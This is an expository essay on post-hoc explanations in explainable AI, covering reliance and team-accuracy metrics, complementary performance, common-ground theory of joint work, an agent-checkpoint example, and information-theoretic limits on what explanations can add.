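# Explanations after the fact and shared reasoning in human–AI teams

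## Explanations given after a decision, and how human–AI decisions are scored

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the output of AI systems understandable to the people who use or oversee them. Most of its methods produce post-hoc explanations, meaning that the system first gives an answer, and then the system or a separate method explains it. These explanations are meant to help people tell when to follow the system and when to overrule it.

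In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States to type in a diagnosis for each of twenty patient cases, based on a few lines of history and at least one CT or MRI image. Some worked alone. The others also saw advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. The advice was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five candidates with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. The bare diagnosis added 5.0 points and the ranked list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Part of the step-by-step advantage may come from better advice rather than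 better explanation, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format, the effect of the step-by-step text was no longer significant, though a regression that adjusted for correctness still showed a benefit.

Researchers disagree about whether a system that explains its decision afterward is collaborating with the person who uses it. Defenders say a good justification gives a radiologist, for example, what she needs to accept or reject the system's answer. Critics reply that the justification comes too late, because the system has already settled what to look at and what to conclude, and she can only accept or reject the result. *Rationalize* (2026), which sets out a framework for shared reasoning, proposes that a person should be able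 to object to a single assumption or inference and have the system revise that part. This depends on common ground, meaning the beliefs, goals and assumptions that partners share and know they share. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) argues that stable collaboration depends on being able to build and repair common ground.

### Two senses of "post-hoc"

"Post hoc" means "after this", but writers differ on what the explanation comes after. In the radiology experiment, the explanation came after GPT-4's answer but before the radiologist's diagnosis, so it could still change the outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this set-up AI-advised decision making, in which an AI recommends something and may explain it, and a person makes the final decision using the facts of the case, the recommendation and any explanation. Most experiments on explanations take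 this form.

Other authors call an explanation post-hoc when it comes after the event it explains. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines this condition as t_E > t_X, where t_E is the time of the explanation and t_X is the time of the event. *XABPs* (2025), on automated business processes, likewise reserves the term for explanations that follow execution and help people audit or debug the process or understand its outcome. For example, a program gives a post-hoc explanation when it refunds forty customers and then reports why.

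A system that returns one answer to one input can only explain that answer afterwards. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents, which take a series of actions with software tools, can explain themselves during planning, between planning and execution, after each action or at the very end. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) had already sorted explanations into those given before, during and after the task, and tied the timing to the purpose. For example, a lawyer may want a decision certified before the agent acts, while someone who hopes to learn from the case needs the explanation afterwards.

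Evidence about explanations given before a decision does not automatically apply to reports given after an action. Researchers can score an explanation given beforehand by the decision that follows. A report on a finished action cannot improve that action, so any benefit appears later, when someone traces a fault, reverses a step or gives a clearer instruction. The two also explain different things. *From Features to Actions* (2026) contrasts a single prediction, y = f(x), with an agent's whole trajectory of states, actions and observations, where success or failure depends on the trajectory as a whole rather than on any one choice in it. So even if heat maps fail to help radiologists, an activity log may still help an engineer find the step that went wrong. Similarly, the objection that a report comes too late does not apply to a justification that a physician reads before prescribing.

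The timing of explanations also varies within AI-advised decisions. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes an experiment with 628 participants. Some saw an explanation before making any decision, and others saw it after entering an initial decision. The timing affected how they experienced the explanation but not the objective outcomes. Both groups were still deciding, so this null result does not apply to reports given after the action.

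### Kinds of explanation

A feature-importance explanation scores or highlights the parts of the input that most affected a model's prediction. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the explanation might show that existing debt counted heavily against the applicant and a steady job slightly in their favour. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME varies the input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the original for similar inputs. SHAP divides the prediction among the features, crediting each with its average contribution across all possible combinations of the others. For images, the result is usually a heat map. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, made their heat maps by blacking out one small square of the picture at a time and recording how much the model's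 score changed.

An example-based explanation would show the bank's clerk a few earlier applicants who resembled this one and then defaulted. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the model's answer. For example, the model would have approved a loan of 8,000 instead of 10,000. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) groups both types as scenarios that illustrate a prediction and distinguishes them from methods that measure each feature's influence.

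A rationale is ordinary prose that argues for the answer, such as "Repayments already take half of this applicant's income, so a further loan would be hard to service." Language models have made rationales easy to produce. Cohen and colleagues got theirs by showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, a visual puzzle and asking it for the best choice with three or four lines of logic.

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before its final answer, such as "income 3,000, repayments 1,500, so half is committed; the job is stable, but the last loan ran late". It still works as a post-hoc explanation when the person first sees it alongside a finished recommendation, as the radiologists did. A trace can be pages long, and the person may see a summary instead ("checked debts against income and found them too high"). Length may matter less than expected. In an experiment with 752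 participants, Chen, Gao and Liang (*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, 2025) found that brief and extensive displays of reasoning both raised trust in the AI and agreement with it.

Some models need no separate explanation, because a person can read them directly. A lender might add two points for a steady job, subtract three for a missed payment and approve anyone who scores above five, and that rule explains each decision. MYCIN, a medical program of the early 1970s, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. LIME and SHAP approximate models that are too complicated to read, so their explanations can vary in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the answer. Readable models avoid this problem, but Fok reports that the studies that tested whether they lead to better decisions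 found no significant difference.

### Scoring the decisions

An explanation can help when the AI is right and the person doubts it, or when the AI is wrong and the person might miss the error. Cohen and colleagues measure these two cases separately. The agreement rate is the share of the AI's correct answers that the person accepts. The recovery rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one.

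*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the standard terms for the two failures, calling it over-reliance to accept a wrong answer and under-reliance to reject a right one. The under-reliance rate is 100% minus the agreement rate. The over-reliance and recovery rates need not total 100%, because on a question with five options a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

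The two rates combine into a single score. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, observe that a final decision can be correct in only two ways: the person went along with a correct recommendation, or correctly overrode a wrong one. With each part written as a rate, that gives

team accuracy = AI accuracy × agreement rate + (1 − AI accuracy) × recovery rate

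In an invented example, an AI is right in 60 of 100 cases. A person accepts 54 of those 60 answers, an agreement rate of 90%, and corrects 10 of the 40 errors, a recovery rate of 25%, so the team gets 64 cases right. When the AI adds a persuasive explanation, the person accepts 58 of the correct answers but corrects only 4 of the errors. Agreement rises to about 97%, recovery falls to 10%, and the team gets 62 cases right.

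The effect of such a shift on the score depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI were right in 90 cases of 100, the same two changes in rate would raise the score from 83.5 to 88, because the AI would make few errors for the person to miss. The person would score higher because they followed the AI more often, but the team would still do worse than the AI alone.

We learn very little from counting how often people follow the AI unless we also check whether it was right when they did. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person who accepts seven of its recommendations. The team gets ten, eight, six or four decisions right, depending on which seven the person accepts.

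The same arithmetic applies to real data. Cohen and colleagues ran one experiment with visual puzzles and another with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They chose items so that the AI was right on exactly 60% of them, and assigned twenty students to each form of support.

| Task and support | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and AI rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
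| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: answer and AI rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: answer and expert's rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students who saw rationales agreed with the AI more and recovered from its errors less than those who saw its probability for each option. This matches the invented example, but the groups were small and the differences were not significant. On the LSAT questions, both rates were higher with the AI's rationale, and the gain in accuracy was large and significant. The two experiments differed in their tasks, models and quality of explanations, so it is unclear which of these accounts for the different results. A 24-point gain over showing only the AI's answer is also unusual. Schoeffer and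 colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which most studies found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations.

A person who rejects an AI's wrong answer must still find the right one. Fok imagines two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with help from an AI. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, they reach 82% and 55%. They treat the advice in exactly the same way, so the gap between them comes entirely from how well each can classify the images after rejecting the AI's answer.

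Over-reliance is also measured by outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the person judged well. Someone who is right 60% of the time would be sensible to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, but on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, following it still counts as over-reliance. Fok would rather assess the person's policy for relying on the AI, by asking whether they defer when it can be expected to do better than they would.

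Agreement also does not always show that the AI influenced the person, who may already have had the same correct answer. For that reason, in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answer before seeing the AI's answer and can then revise their own. This isolates the effect of the advice but makes the task less realistic. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people at work often see the recommendation straight away, and that a first answer can anchor the second.

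### Complementary performance

A team can outperform the person alone without outperforming the AI alone, which gives little reason to keep the person involved. Complementary performance is a stricter standard that requires the team to outperform both. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines it in terms of errors, requiring the team's loss to be lower than both individual losses. The team beats the AI whenever the person corrects more of the AI's wrong answers than they spoil right ones. In the invented example, the person corrects 10 answers and spoils 6 without the explanation, and corrects 4 and spoils 2 with it, so the team beats the AI in both versions. If the same person would have scored 63 unaided, only the version without the explanation is complementary.

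Showing complementary performance requires data on both the AI alone and people alone. On the LSAT questions, students given AI rationales comfortably beat the AI's 60%, but Cohen and colleagues tested no unaided group, so complementary performance remains unproven there. They did test an unaided group on the puzzles, where students alone scored 24.6% and the best group with support scored 60.5%, half a point above the AI.

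Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, compared physicians alone, the AI alone, and physicians with the AI. They asked 228 American critical-care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for hard cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A panel of experts had already rated every option. Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and always following the AI's recommendation would have done so 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation did better than both, at 56.3%, but their gain over unaided physicians was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

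The sepsis study also shows a limit of classifying decisions only as accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. The treatments formed a grid of doses, and when the advice was poor, physicians who had seen it tended to choose a plan one step away from the recommended one more often than unaided physicians did (38.8% against 25.5%, p = 0.09). Those neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. When a physician chose an optimal neighbouring plan, a recovery rate would count it as correcting the AI, even though the poor recommendation had likely helped the physician find it.

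Ferrario and colleagues add that complementary performance is known only once the correct answer is known, so it cannot guide a radiologist who is still reading a scan. It is also relative, so two poor decision-makers can achieve it by performing slightly better together than either does alone. The definition doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time it took.

Self-reported trust is a different measure from either rate. Schoeffer and colleagues describe trust as an attitude towards the whole system that develops over time, and reliance as what a person does with a recommendation. Someone short of time may follow advice they distrust. In the LSAT experiment, students gave the probability display a slightly higher average trust rating than the expert's rationale (4.00 against 3.80 out of 5) but scored lower with it. Confidence can also rise when accuracy does not. Cohen and colleagues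 had 27 other students answer visual puzzles alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation added. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% with the explanation. Their average confidence stayed flat until the explanation was added, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

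## What joint work requires beyond a justification

The objection that a justification comes too late rests on a theory of how people work together, much of which goes back to the psychologist Herbert Clark's studies of conversation. *Using language* (Clark, 1996) defines a joint action as one that several people carry out in coordination with each other. When Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers waltz, for example, each adjusts to the other. Dancing the same steps in separate rooms would not be a joint action.

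### Proposals, acknowledgments and repairs

Clark's *Social Actions, Social Commitments* describes two people, called Ann and Burton, assembling a TV stand from a kit. One held a board while the other attached the next one to it, and they talked about who should do what as they worked. In much of this talk, one person made a proposal and the other responded. Burton picked up the top piece and said, "Now let's do this one." Ann said "Okay", which committed them both to attaching it next.

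A partner can accept, alter, reject or disregard a proposal. When Burton asked whether a peg was big enough, Ann offered a guess rather than a yes or no. She thought it would do because it could not come out the other side, and Burton went along with that. Clark treats the conclusion as belonging to both of them. A person who can only accept or reject an AI's recommendation cannot give a qualified answer like Ann's.

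For a proposal to work, both people have to understand it in the same way. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the process of establishing this shared understanding "grounding". One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She doesn't catch the end and asks, "have a car?" He says "yeah", and she answers no. Her question lets him confirm what she heard, and her answer shows him that she understood.

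Silence is weak evidence of understanding, so people look for stronger evidence, such as a nod, a fitting reply or steady attention. How much they need depends on their purpose. A nod is enough in casual talk, but when British telephone operators read out a number, callers repeated it back more than 70% of the time. People also break long instructions into pieces. In an exchange about assembling a pump, an expert named a part, waited for the novice's "okay", and only then explained where to put it. Clark and Brennan observe that "faults tend to snowball", which gives speakers a reason to repair them quickly.

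A long rationale below a finished answer skips most of this process. A radiologist has to read the whole text before she can respond, and clicking "agree" afterwards doesn't show which parts she understood. One advantage of written text over speech is that she can reread it.

Clark's model may not fit every kind of teamwork equally well. *Reconsidering Common Ground* applied it to an exchange recorded during abdominal surgery and ran into difficulties.

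### What a team needs

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), Klein, Feltovich and colleagues extended Clark's ideas to teamwork by looking at relay races, road traffic and the coaching of high-school football. They count work as joint only if the parties intend to work together and their actions depend on each other. By this definition, two researchers who each write half a paper and paste the halves together are working in parallel.

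*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) sets out four basic requirements for joint activity. The parties must agree to work together, though this agreement usually goes unspoken. They must be able to predict each other's actions, and to redirect each other when conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, which means noticing and repairing misunderstandings as the work goes on.

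To illustrate the agreement, Klein and colleagues imagine a driver, Alice, who leads Bob home from a party. She drives more slowly than she would alone and avoids complicated shortcuts. If she decides to go somewhere else, she has to let him know.

They also describe a study of cockpit automation by Sarter and Woods in which common ground broke down. Pilots in a flight simulator programmed a landing on one runway, with altitude limits at points along the way. Air traffic control then switched them to another runway. When the pilots entered the change, the software deleted the altitude limits, which still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed, and 12 of the 14 who did could not recover before the plane broke the limits.

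The pilots had control, since they were free to enter the limits again, but they lacked information while it was still useful. An accurate explanation after landing would have helped them only on later flights.

Klein and colleagues did not think that the machines of their time could be full members of a team. A navigation service, for example, could not find the least confusing route for a traveller, because it had no information about which landmarks the traveller would recognise. A current language model can get that information from the traveller in conversation. Klein and colleagues also discuss the researcher William Clancey, who would call such systems assistants because he thinks true collaborators need projects of their own. The practical requirements don't depend on whether a system counts as a collaborator. A pilot needs to know what the autopilot will do next in either case.

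### Observability, predictability and directability

Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis helped develop coactive design, a method for building robots that work as interdependent teammates rather than remote-controlled tools or independent machines. It has three main requirements. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

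A warehouse worker whose robot carries boxes for her should be able to see that it has detected her, tell which way it will turn, and send it to another aisle. A design can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A passenger in a driverless taxi may see the route on a screen without being able to change it, and the warehouse worker may be able to stop the robot without knowing why it was heading for the wall.

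How much a team needs beyond a justification depends on how its members rely on each other. The research institute IHMC (2017) distinguishes required dependencies from opportunistic ones. A worker has a required dependency on a robot if a box is too heavy for her to lift alone. The dependency is opportunistic if she could manage alone but would find it useful for the robot to warn her about a spill in the next aisle.

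A justification mostly helps with observability, because it can show what the system took into account. A person who reads many justifications may also get better at predicting the system, but reading them does not let the person redirect it.

In the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, shared cooperative activity also requires a willingness to help. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) applies this account to AI agents under three headings: commitment to the shared activity, responsiveness to the partner's intentions and actions, and support, or readiness to help the partner do their part. A system that displayed its plan and obeyed every instruction would still fall short if, for example, it detected that a nurse had misread a dose and gave no warning. Intelligibility is one of seven issues Cila lists for designers. The others include delegating tasks, offering help and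 requesting it.

### Live information and backward-looking explanation

The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes two things that people often call transparency. Display transparency gives a person a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, while explainability provides information afterward about why it took an action or made a recommendation.

The committee believes that people in fast-moving operations will rely mainly on the live display to make decisions, and that explanations will mostly help them understand the system better for the next occasion. When people have time to read, both the display and the explanations can affect the decision.

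However, a display does not create common ground by itself. Klein and colleagues describe an army exercise in which a large screen showed everyone the same map. When an important event appeared on it, the brigade commander could not tell from the screen whether one of his staff had noticed, so he radioed to check.

### The argument, premise by premise

Together, these accounts suggest an argument against relying on justifications:

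1. People who work together need information while they can still adjust what they do.
2. A justification arrives after the choice it justifies.
3. It runs one way, from the system to the person.
4. It defends one option.

The conclusion is that a justification does not give people what they need for joint work. Premises 1 and 2 concern timing, premise 3 control, and premise 4 one-sidedness.

The altitude study is good evidence that coordination needs timely information, but how much it needs depends on the work. People with separate tasks may need to hear from each other only at the end. Information delivered during a task can also disrupt it. Klein and colleagues mention aviation accidents that interruptions contributed to, such as when air traffic controllers questioned pilots during a checklist and the pilots then skipped critical steps. Some researchers cited by the National Academies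 argue that people in demanding military operations are too busy to evaluate an AI during the task. They propose providing the information in training and briefings beforehand, or in reviews afterwards. The briefings would still satisfy premise 1, since people would have the information before they needed it.

A physician who reads a system's justification before prescribing can still act on it, even though it comes after the system's choice. The delay does harm when the system has already acted, or when so much work depends on its choice that changing course is difficult. If the system can recalculate in seconds after she corrects an input, she loses very little by seeing its answer first.

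Depending on the design, a justification can be one-way or part of an exchange, as when a person questions a chatbot about its answer. For joint work, it also matters whether an objection changes anything. If the chatbot responds to every objection by defending the same answer, the person has no control over the result. The National Academies add that researchers have paid little attention to how people explain their own goals and reasons to the system.

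Even a timely two-way exchange can fail. Klein and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which the fuel gauge indicated a leak in one wing. The captain wanted to know whether the leak was real, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The plane was handling badly, but the first officer was managing to keep it level, so he said no. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

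A justification in the form of a rationale supports one option, but the ranked list of diagnoses that some of the radiologists saw covered several. Proposing a single option is also normal in joint work. Burton proposed attaching the top piece next without giving a reason, which was harmless because Ann could see the other pieces and suggest a different one. A one-sided justification is more dangerous when the person cannot easily see the alternatives, or when such justifications are as persuasive for wrong answers as for right ones.

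The premises therefore support the narrower conclusion that a justification is a poor basis for joint work if it arrives when the outcome is hard to change, or if the person cannot get the system to revise part of its answer. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other. A system might share its plan early but let nobody edit it, or it might present only a finished draft but give the person a good deal of control through a button for redoing any section.

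### A wrong assumption in a ten-step task

A hypothetical example shows how much timing can matter. A manager asks an AI agent for a report on last year's sales. In step 1, the agent collects the records. In step 2, it selects those from January to December, although the manager meant the financial year, which began in April. In steps 3 to 9, it cleans the figures, totals them, compares them with targets and turns them into charts and text. In step 10, it emails the report to the regional managers. Every step takes the same amount of work, and everything from step 2 onwards depends on the dates.

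| When the manager sees the dates and corrects them | Steps to redo | Total steps carried out |
|---|---|---|
| In a plan, before step 1 | 0 | 10 |
| At a checkpoint, after step 5 | 4 (steps 2 to 5) | 14 |
| In the final report, after step 10 | 9 (steps 2 to 10) | 19 |

In general, if the mistake enters at step k and the manager corrects it after step n, the agent has to redo n − k + 1 steps. This count understates the damage in the last row, because the regional managers have already read the wrong figures, and sending them a correction can't undo that. If fewer steps depended on the dates, all the differences would be smaller. For example, if only steps 2, 6 and 9 used the dates, the agent would have to redo one step after the checkpoint and three after the final report.

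The table assumes that the manager notices the mistake as soon as the agent shows her its work. If the agent writes only "select last year's records" in its plan, she will approve it and the misunderstanding will remain. Klein and colleagues think this kind of breakdown is common. One person assumes that another knows something, the other doesn't know there is anything to ask, and the lack of a question seems to the first person to confirm that all is well. In their example, a speaker asked an assistant to send his presentation to a colleague who was giving the talk in his place. She sent the slides without the exercise handouts because she took "presentation" to mean only the slides. The speaker discovered this the day before his colleague was due to leave. To be useful, the agent's plan has to include the actual dates.

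A plan also cannot include a choice that comes up only during the work. For example, the agent may find two dates for each sale in the records, an order date and a delivery date. Unless it stops to ask which to use, the manager's first chance to learn of the choice is at the checkpoint.

Checkpoints take time even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a mistake like this one occurs in one task out of ten, and the manager catches half of these mistakes at the checkpoint and the rest in the final report. The checkpoint then saves five steps in one task out of twenty, or an average of a quarter of a step per task. If each step takes an hour of someone's time, the checkpoint is worthwhile if it takes up to 15 minutes.

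An AI agent might redo all nine steps in two minutes, so avoiding rework would hardly matter. The remaining concerns would be the time the manager spends checking the new version and any action the agent cannot reverse. She would still want to prevent the email in step 10, so the best place for a checkpoint would be just before it.

She also needs control over the agent. If she can read the plan but can't edit it or stop the work, she only learns sooner, from seeing the dates early, that the report will be wrong.

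### Teams that say little

Good human teams often say little while they work, which seems to be a reason not to ask an AI for plans and updates during a task. Klein and colleagues think that long-practised teams coordinate mostly with little overt communication, because the state of the work makes the next move obvious. For example, a relay runner needs only one word to tell a teammate to reach back for the baton.

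They also describe a senior anaesthetist who returned to an operation, saw on the monitors that the patient's heart was beating too fast, and remarked on it. The resident replied that this was better than too slow. That short reply was enough to correct the senior doctor's understanding of what had happened, which was that the heart rate had dropped and the resident's treatment had then raised it too far.

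Such teams need few words because they did most of their explaining earlier, in training and in previous work together. The same thing happened on a small scale with the TV stand, when Ann inserted a peg and both she and Burton then assumed she would insert the next one. People who know a system well may likewise need little explanation from it during a task, just as people using a spreadsheet don't want to approve a plan each time it adds up a column.

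But members of practised teams also watch each other. A relay runner waiting for the baton can see that a teammate is tiring and start more slowly. A person usually cannot see an AI agent at work unless its designers provide a way. *Ten Challenges* gives the example of automation that compensates for ice on a wing without showing the crew that it is doing so. When the automation reaches its limits, the crew may have to take over late and unprepared.

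Experience with a system is not always enough either. The pilots in the altitude study were experienced, and most still failed to correct the problem in time. The National Academies point out that developers can also update AI systems remotely with little notice to users. An understanding built up over months may then become inaccurate.

The example of practised teams suggests that post-hoc explanations can still be useful in joint work. If partners build much of their shared understanding between tasks, an explanation of a finished task can help them with the next one, as a debriefing helps a flight crew. How much it helps depends partly on how much new information it gives them.

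## How much new information an explanation can carry

Some explanations contain no new evidence about the case. Suppose a physician and an AI examine the same chest X-ray, and the AI predicts heart disease. The software then computes a heat map from the image and the prediction, both of which she already has. The heat map may still draw her attention to a shadow in the X-ray that she overlooked.

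Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this observation into a theorem. They value an explanation by how much it could improve a particular decision. In one of their examples, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not ordering one scores a value between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 in the example below.

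Say 40% of patients have the disease. With no information about individual patients, the best policy is to biopsy nobody, because a biopsy would score 0.4 on average. Now suppose half the X-rays show a shadow, and 70% of those patients have the disease, compared with 10% of the others. Someone who knew these figures would order a biopsy for every patient with a shadow and for nobody else. This policy would score 0.7 on the patients with a shadow and 0.5 on the rest, for an average of 0.6.

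The theorem concerns an ideal reasoner of this kind, who knows exactly how often each finding occurs with the disease and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Nobody with the same information can average more than 0.6. If an AI flags every patient with a shadow and a heat map highlights the shadow, the ideal reasoner's score stays at 0.6, because they already put those patients' risk at 70%.

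### The garbling theorem

A signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from that other signal without learning anything more about the truth. Describing 21.3 degrees as "warm" garbles the temperature, and so does reading the number out over a bad phone line. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) explains that garbling adds noise, so the expected score can stay the same or fall but cannot rise, whatever the decision. David Blackwell proved this in the early 1950s.

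Guo and colleagues write X for the features of the case, Ŷ for the AI's prediction and Z for the explanation. If R is the ideal reasoner's expected score with the information in brackets, their Proposition 1 is

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof shows that adding the explanation Z to the features and the prediction does not change the value of the information. Anyone who has the features and the prediction can run the explanation method to obtain Z, so the larger set of information is a garbling of the smaller one and cannot be worth more. The smaller set is also a garbling of the larger one, since it can be recovered by discarding Z, so it cannot be worth more either.

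The same reasoning applies to the AI's answer, which adds no information for an ideal reasoner who has all of the AI's inputs. The theorem is therefore no stronger an argument against explaining answers than against giving them. AI answers do help people, who are not ideal reasoners, and Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who expects explanations to help is assuming that people fall short of the ideal.

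### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues propose three measures of how much an explanation could help and how much it does help. To continue the invented example, suppose physicians working alone notice 80% of shadows and order a biopsy whenever they notice one, which earns them a score of 0.58. With a heat map, they notice 90% and score 0.59.

| Measure | What it compares | Invented example |
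|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | The ideal reasoner with the X-rays, and with no information about individual patients | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary value | The ideal reasoner with the X-rays, and with only the physicians' unaided decisions | 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02 |
| Behavioural value | Physicians with the explanation, and without it | 0.59 − 0.58 = 0.01 |

The theoretic value depends only on the decision and the available features, so it is the same for every explanation method. If it is small, no explanation can help much. The human-complementary value measures how much of that potential people are not already using.

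Guo and colleagues applied the first two measures to real chest X-rays, with heart disease defined by the results of two blood tests. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score, so there was much to gain from telling patients apart. They then calculated how much an ideal reasoner would gain from seeing only the explanation. Examples of similar patients were worth more than LIME or SHAP scores, but all of them were worth far less than 0.12, because most of the useful information was still in the image.

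The human-complementary value was also about 0.12. Guo and colleagues had no record of real biopsy decisions, so they inferred them by applying rules to radiologists' reports. Since the two values are nearly equal, the inferred decisions must have captured very little of the available information. The reason may lie more in the inference method than in the radiologists, who were not writing their reports to predict a blood test. Nobody showed the explanations to physicians, so the example gives no behavioural value.

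Guo and colleagues could, however, estimate one from two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Heat maps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8, but heat maps that highlighted random words also raised it by 7. Random highlighting contains no information about the review, so much of the gain may have had little to do with the information in the explanations. In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions did not already reflect, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues argue that a pilot study without explanations would have been enough to predict this.

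### What the theorem leaves open

The proposition assumes that the person has the same inputs as the AI. A physician with ten minutes has not read all of a patient's 2,000-page record. If the AI has read it, and its explanation mentions three low potassium readings from last spring, she has learned something about the patient. The same is true if the AI has searched a database she cannot see.

An explanation can also give new information about the AI itself. Guo and colleagues simulated an audit of whether a language model had trained on toxic comments. The explanations described patterns in the model's internal activity, which an auditor cannot work out from a prompt and a reply alone. The three most important patterns contained nearly all the information needed for the task. Another language model, standing in for the human auditor, became 2 points more accurate with three patterns and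 4 points more accurate with five.

The proposition also allows for explanations that help people who have the right inputs but cannot make full use of them. A tired radiologist may misread an image, and a heat map may make the relevant part easier to read. A person who understands the evidence may choose badly under time pressure, and an explanation may help them judge whether the AI is likely to be right or, as Fok and Weld propose, let them check its answer. A language model's rationale may supply medical knowledge that the ideal reasoner has by definition but a junior doctor lacks. A person who knows nothing about the task or the AI is harder to help because they have no basis for judging a heat map. The explanation would have to give them something they can use directly, such as the probability that the AI is right.

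None of this depends on when the explanation arrives. An ideal reasoner who has the image would still learn nothing more from a heat map shown before the prediction, or from a list of evidence for and against each diagnosis drawn entirely from that image. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer early information to late. A plan is different if it reveals what an agent intends to do, because the person usually cannot work that out from the inputs they share. The manager in the sales-report example had the same records as her agent, but only the plan could show her which dates it was going to use.

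### Evidence counted twice

Information that adds nothing is harmless to an ideal reasoner, who can ignore it. It can mislead a person who takes it for new evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model this problem. For squared error and several other common measures of loss, they prove that

gain from AI assistance = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

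The marginal value is what an ideal reasoner would gain by adding the AI's information to the person's. The behavioural penalty is how far the person's actual decisions are from that reasoner's. When the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person would do better without the AI.

The value an AI adds to a person's judgment can differ greatly from its value alone. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them is consulted and flags the patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83%. If the AI has only reacted to the same finding as the physician, the chance is still 6.5%, but a physician who mistakes the second flag for independent confirmation will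 believe it is 83%.

This mistake is called correlation neglect. Its harm depends on the information overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If an AI relies on ten findings and the physician knows seven of them, the overlap is 70%.

The harm can be calculated for a simple case. A person is estimating an unknown number whose variance, before any evidence, is 1. Precision is one divided by variance, so the starting precision is also 1. The person's own evidence has a precision of 4, so its random error has a variance of 1/4. Precisions add, so the person's estimate has a precision of 5 and an expected squared error of 1/5, or 0.200. The person achieves this by giving their evidence a weight of 4/5 and the starting average a weight of 1/5.

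The AI now repeats exactly the same evidence. A person who counts it twice thinks there is a total precision of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, and raises the weight on the evidence to 8/9. The expected squared error becomes

(1/9)² × 1 + (8/9)² × 1/4 = 1/81 + 16/81 = 17/81 ≈ 0.210

The first term comes from the weight left on the starting average, and the second from the random error in the evidence. The estimate gets only about 5% worse. The effect on confidence is much larger. The person believes the expected error has fallen to 1/9, or 0.111, about half the true figure, and so might not order another test.

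If the AI is as precise as the person but only part of its evidence is familiar, Amin and colleagues' formulas give these errors:

| Information overlap | Error if the person allows for the overlap | Error if the person ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 50% | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| 90% | 0.192 | 0.200 |
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.210 |

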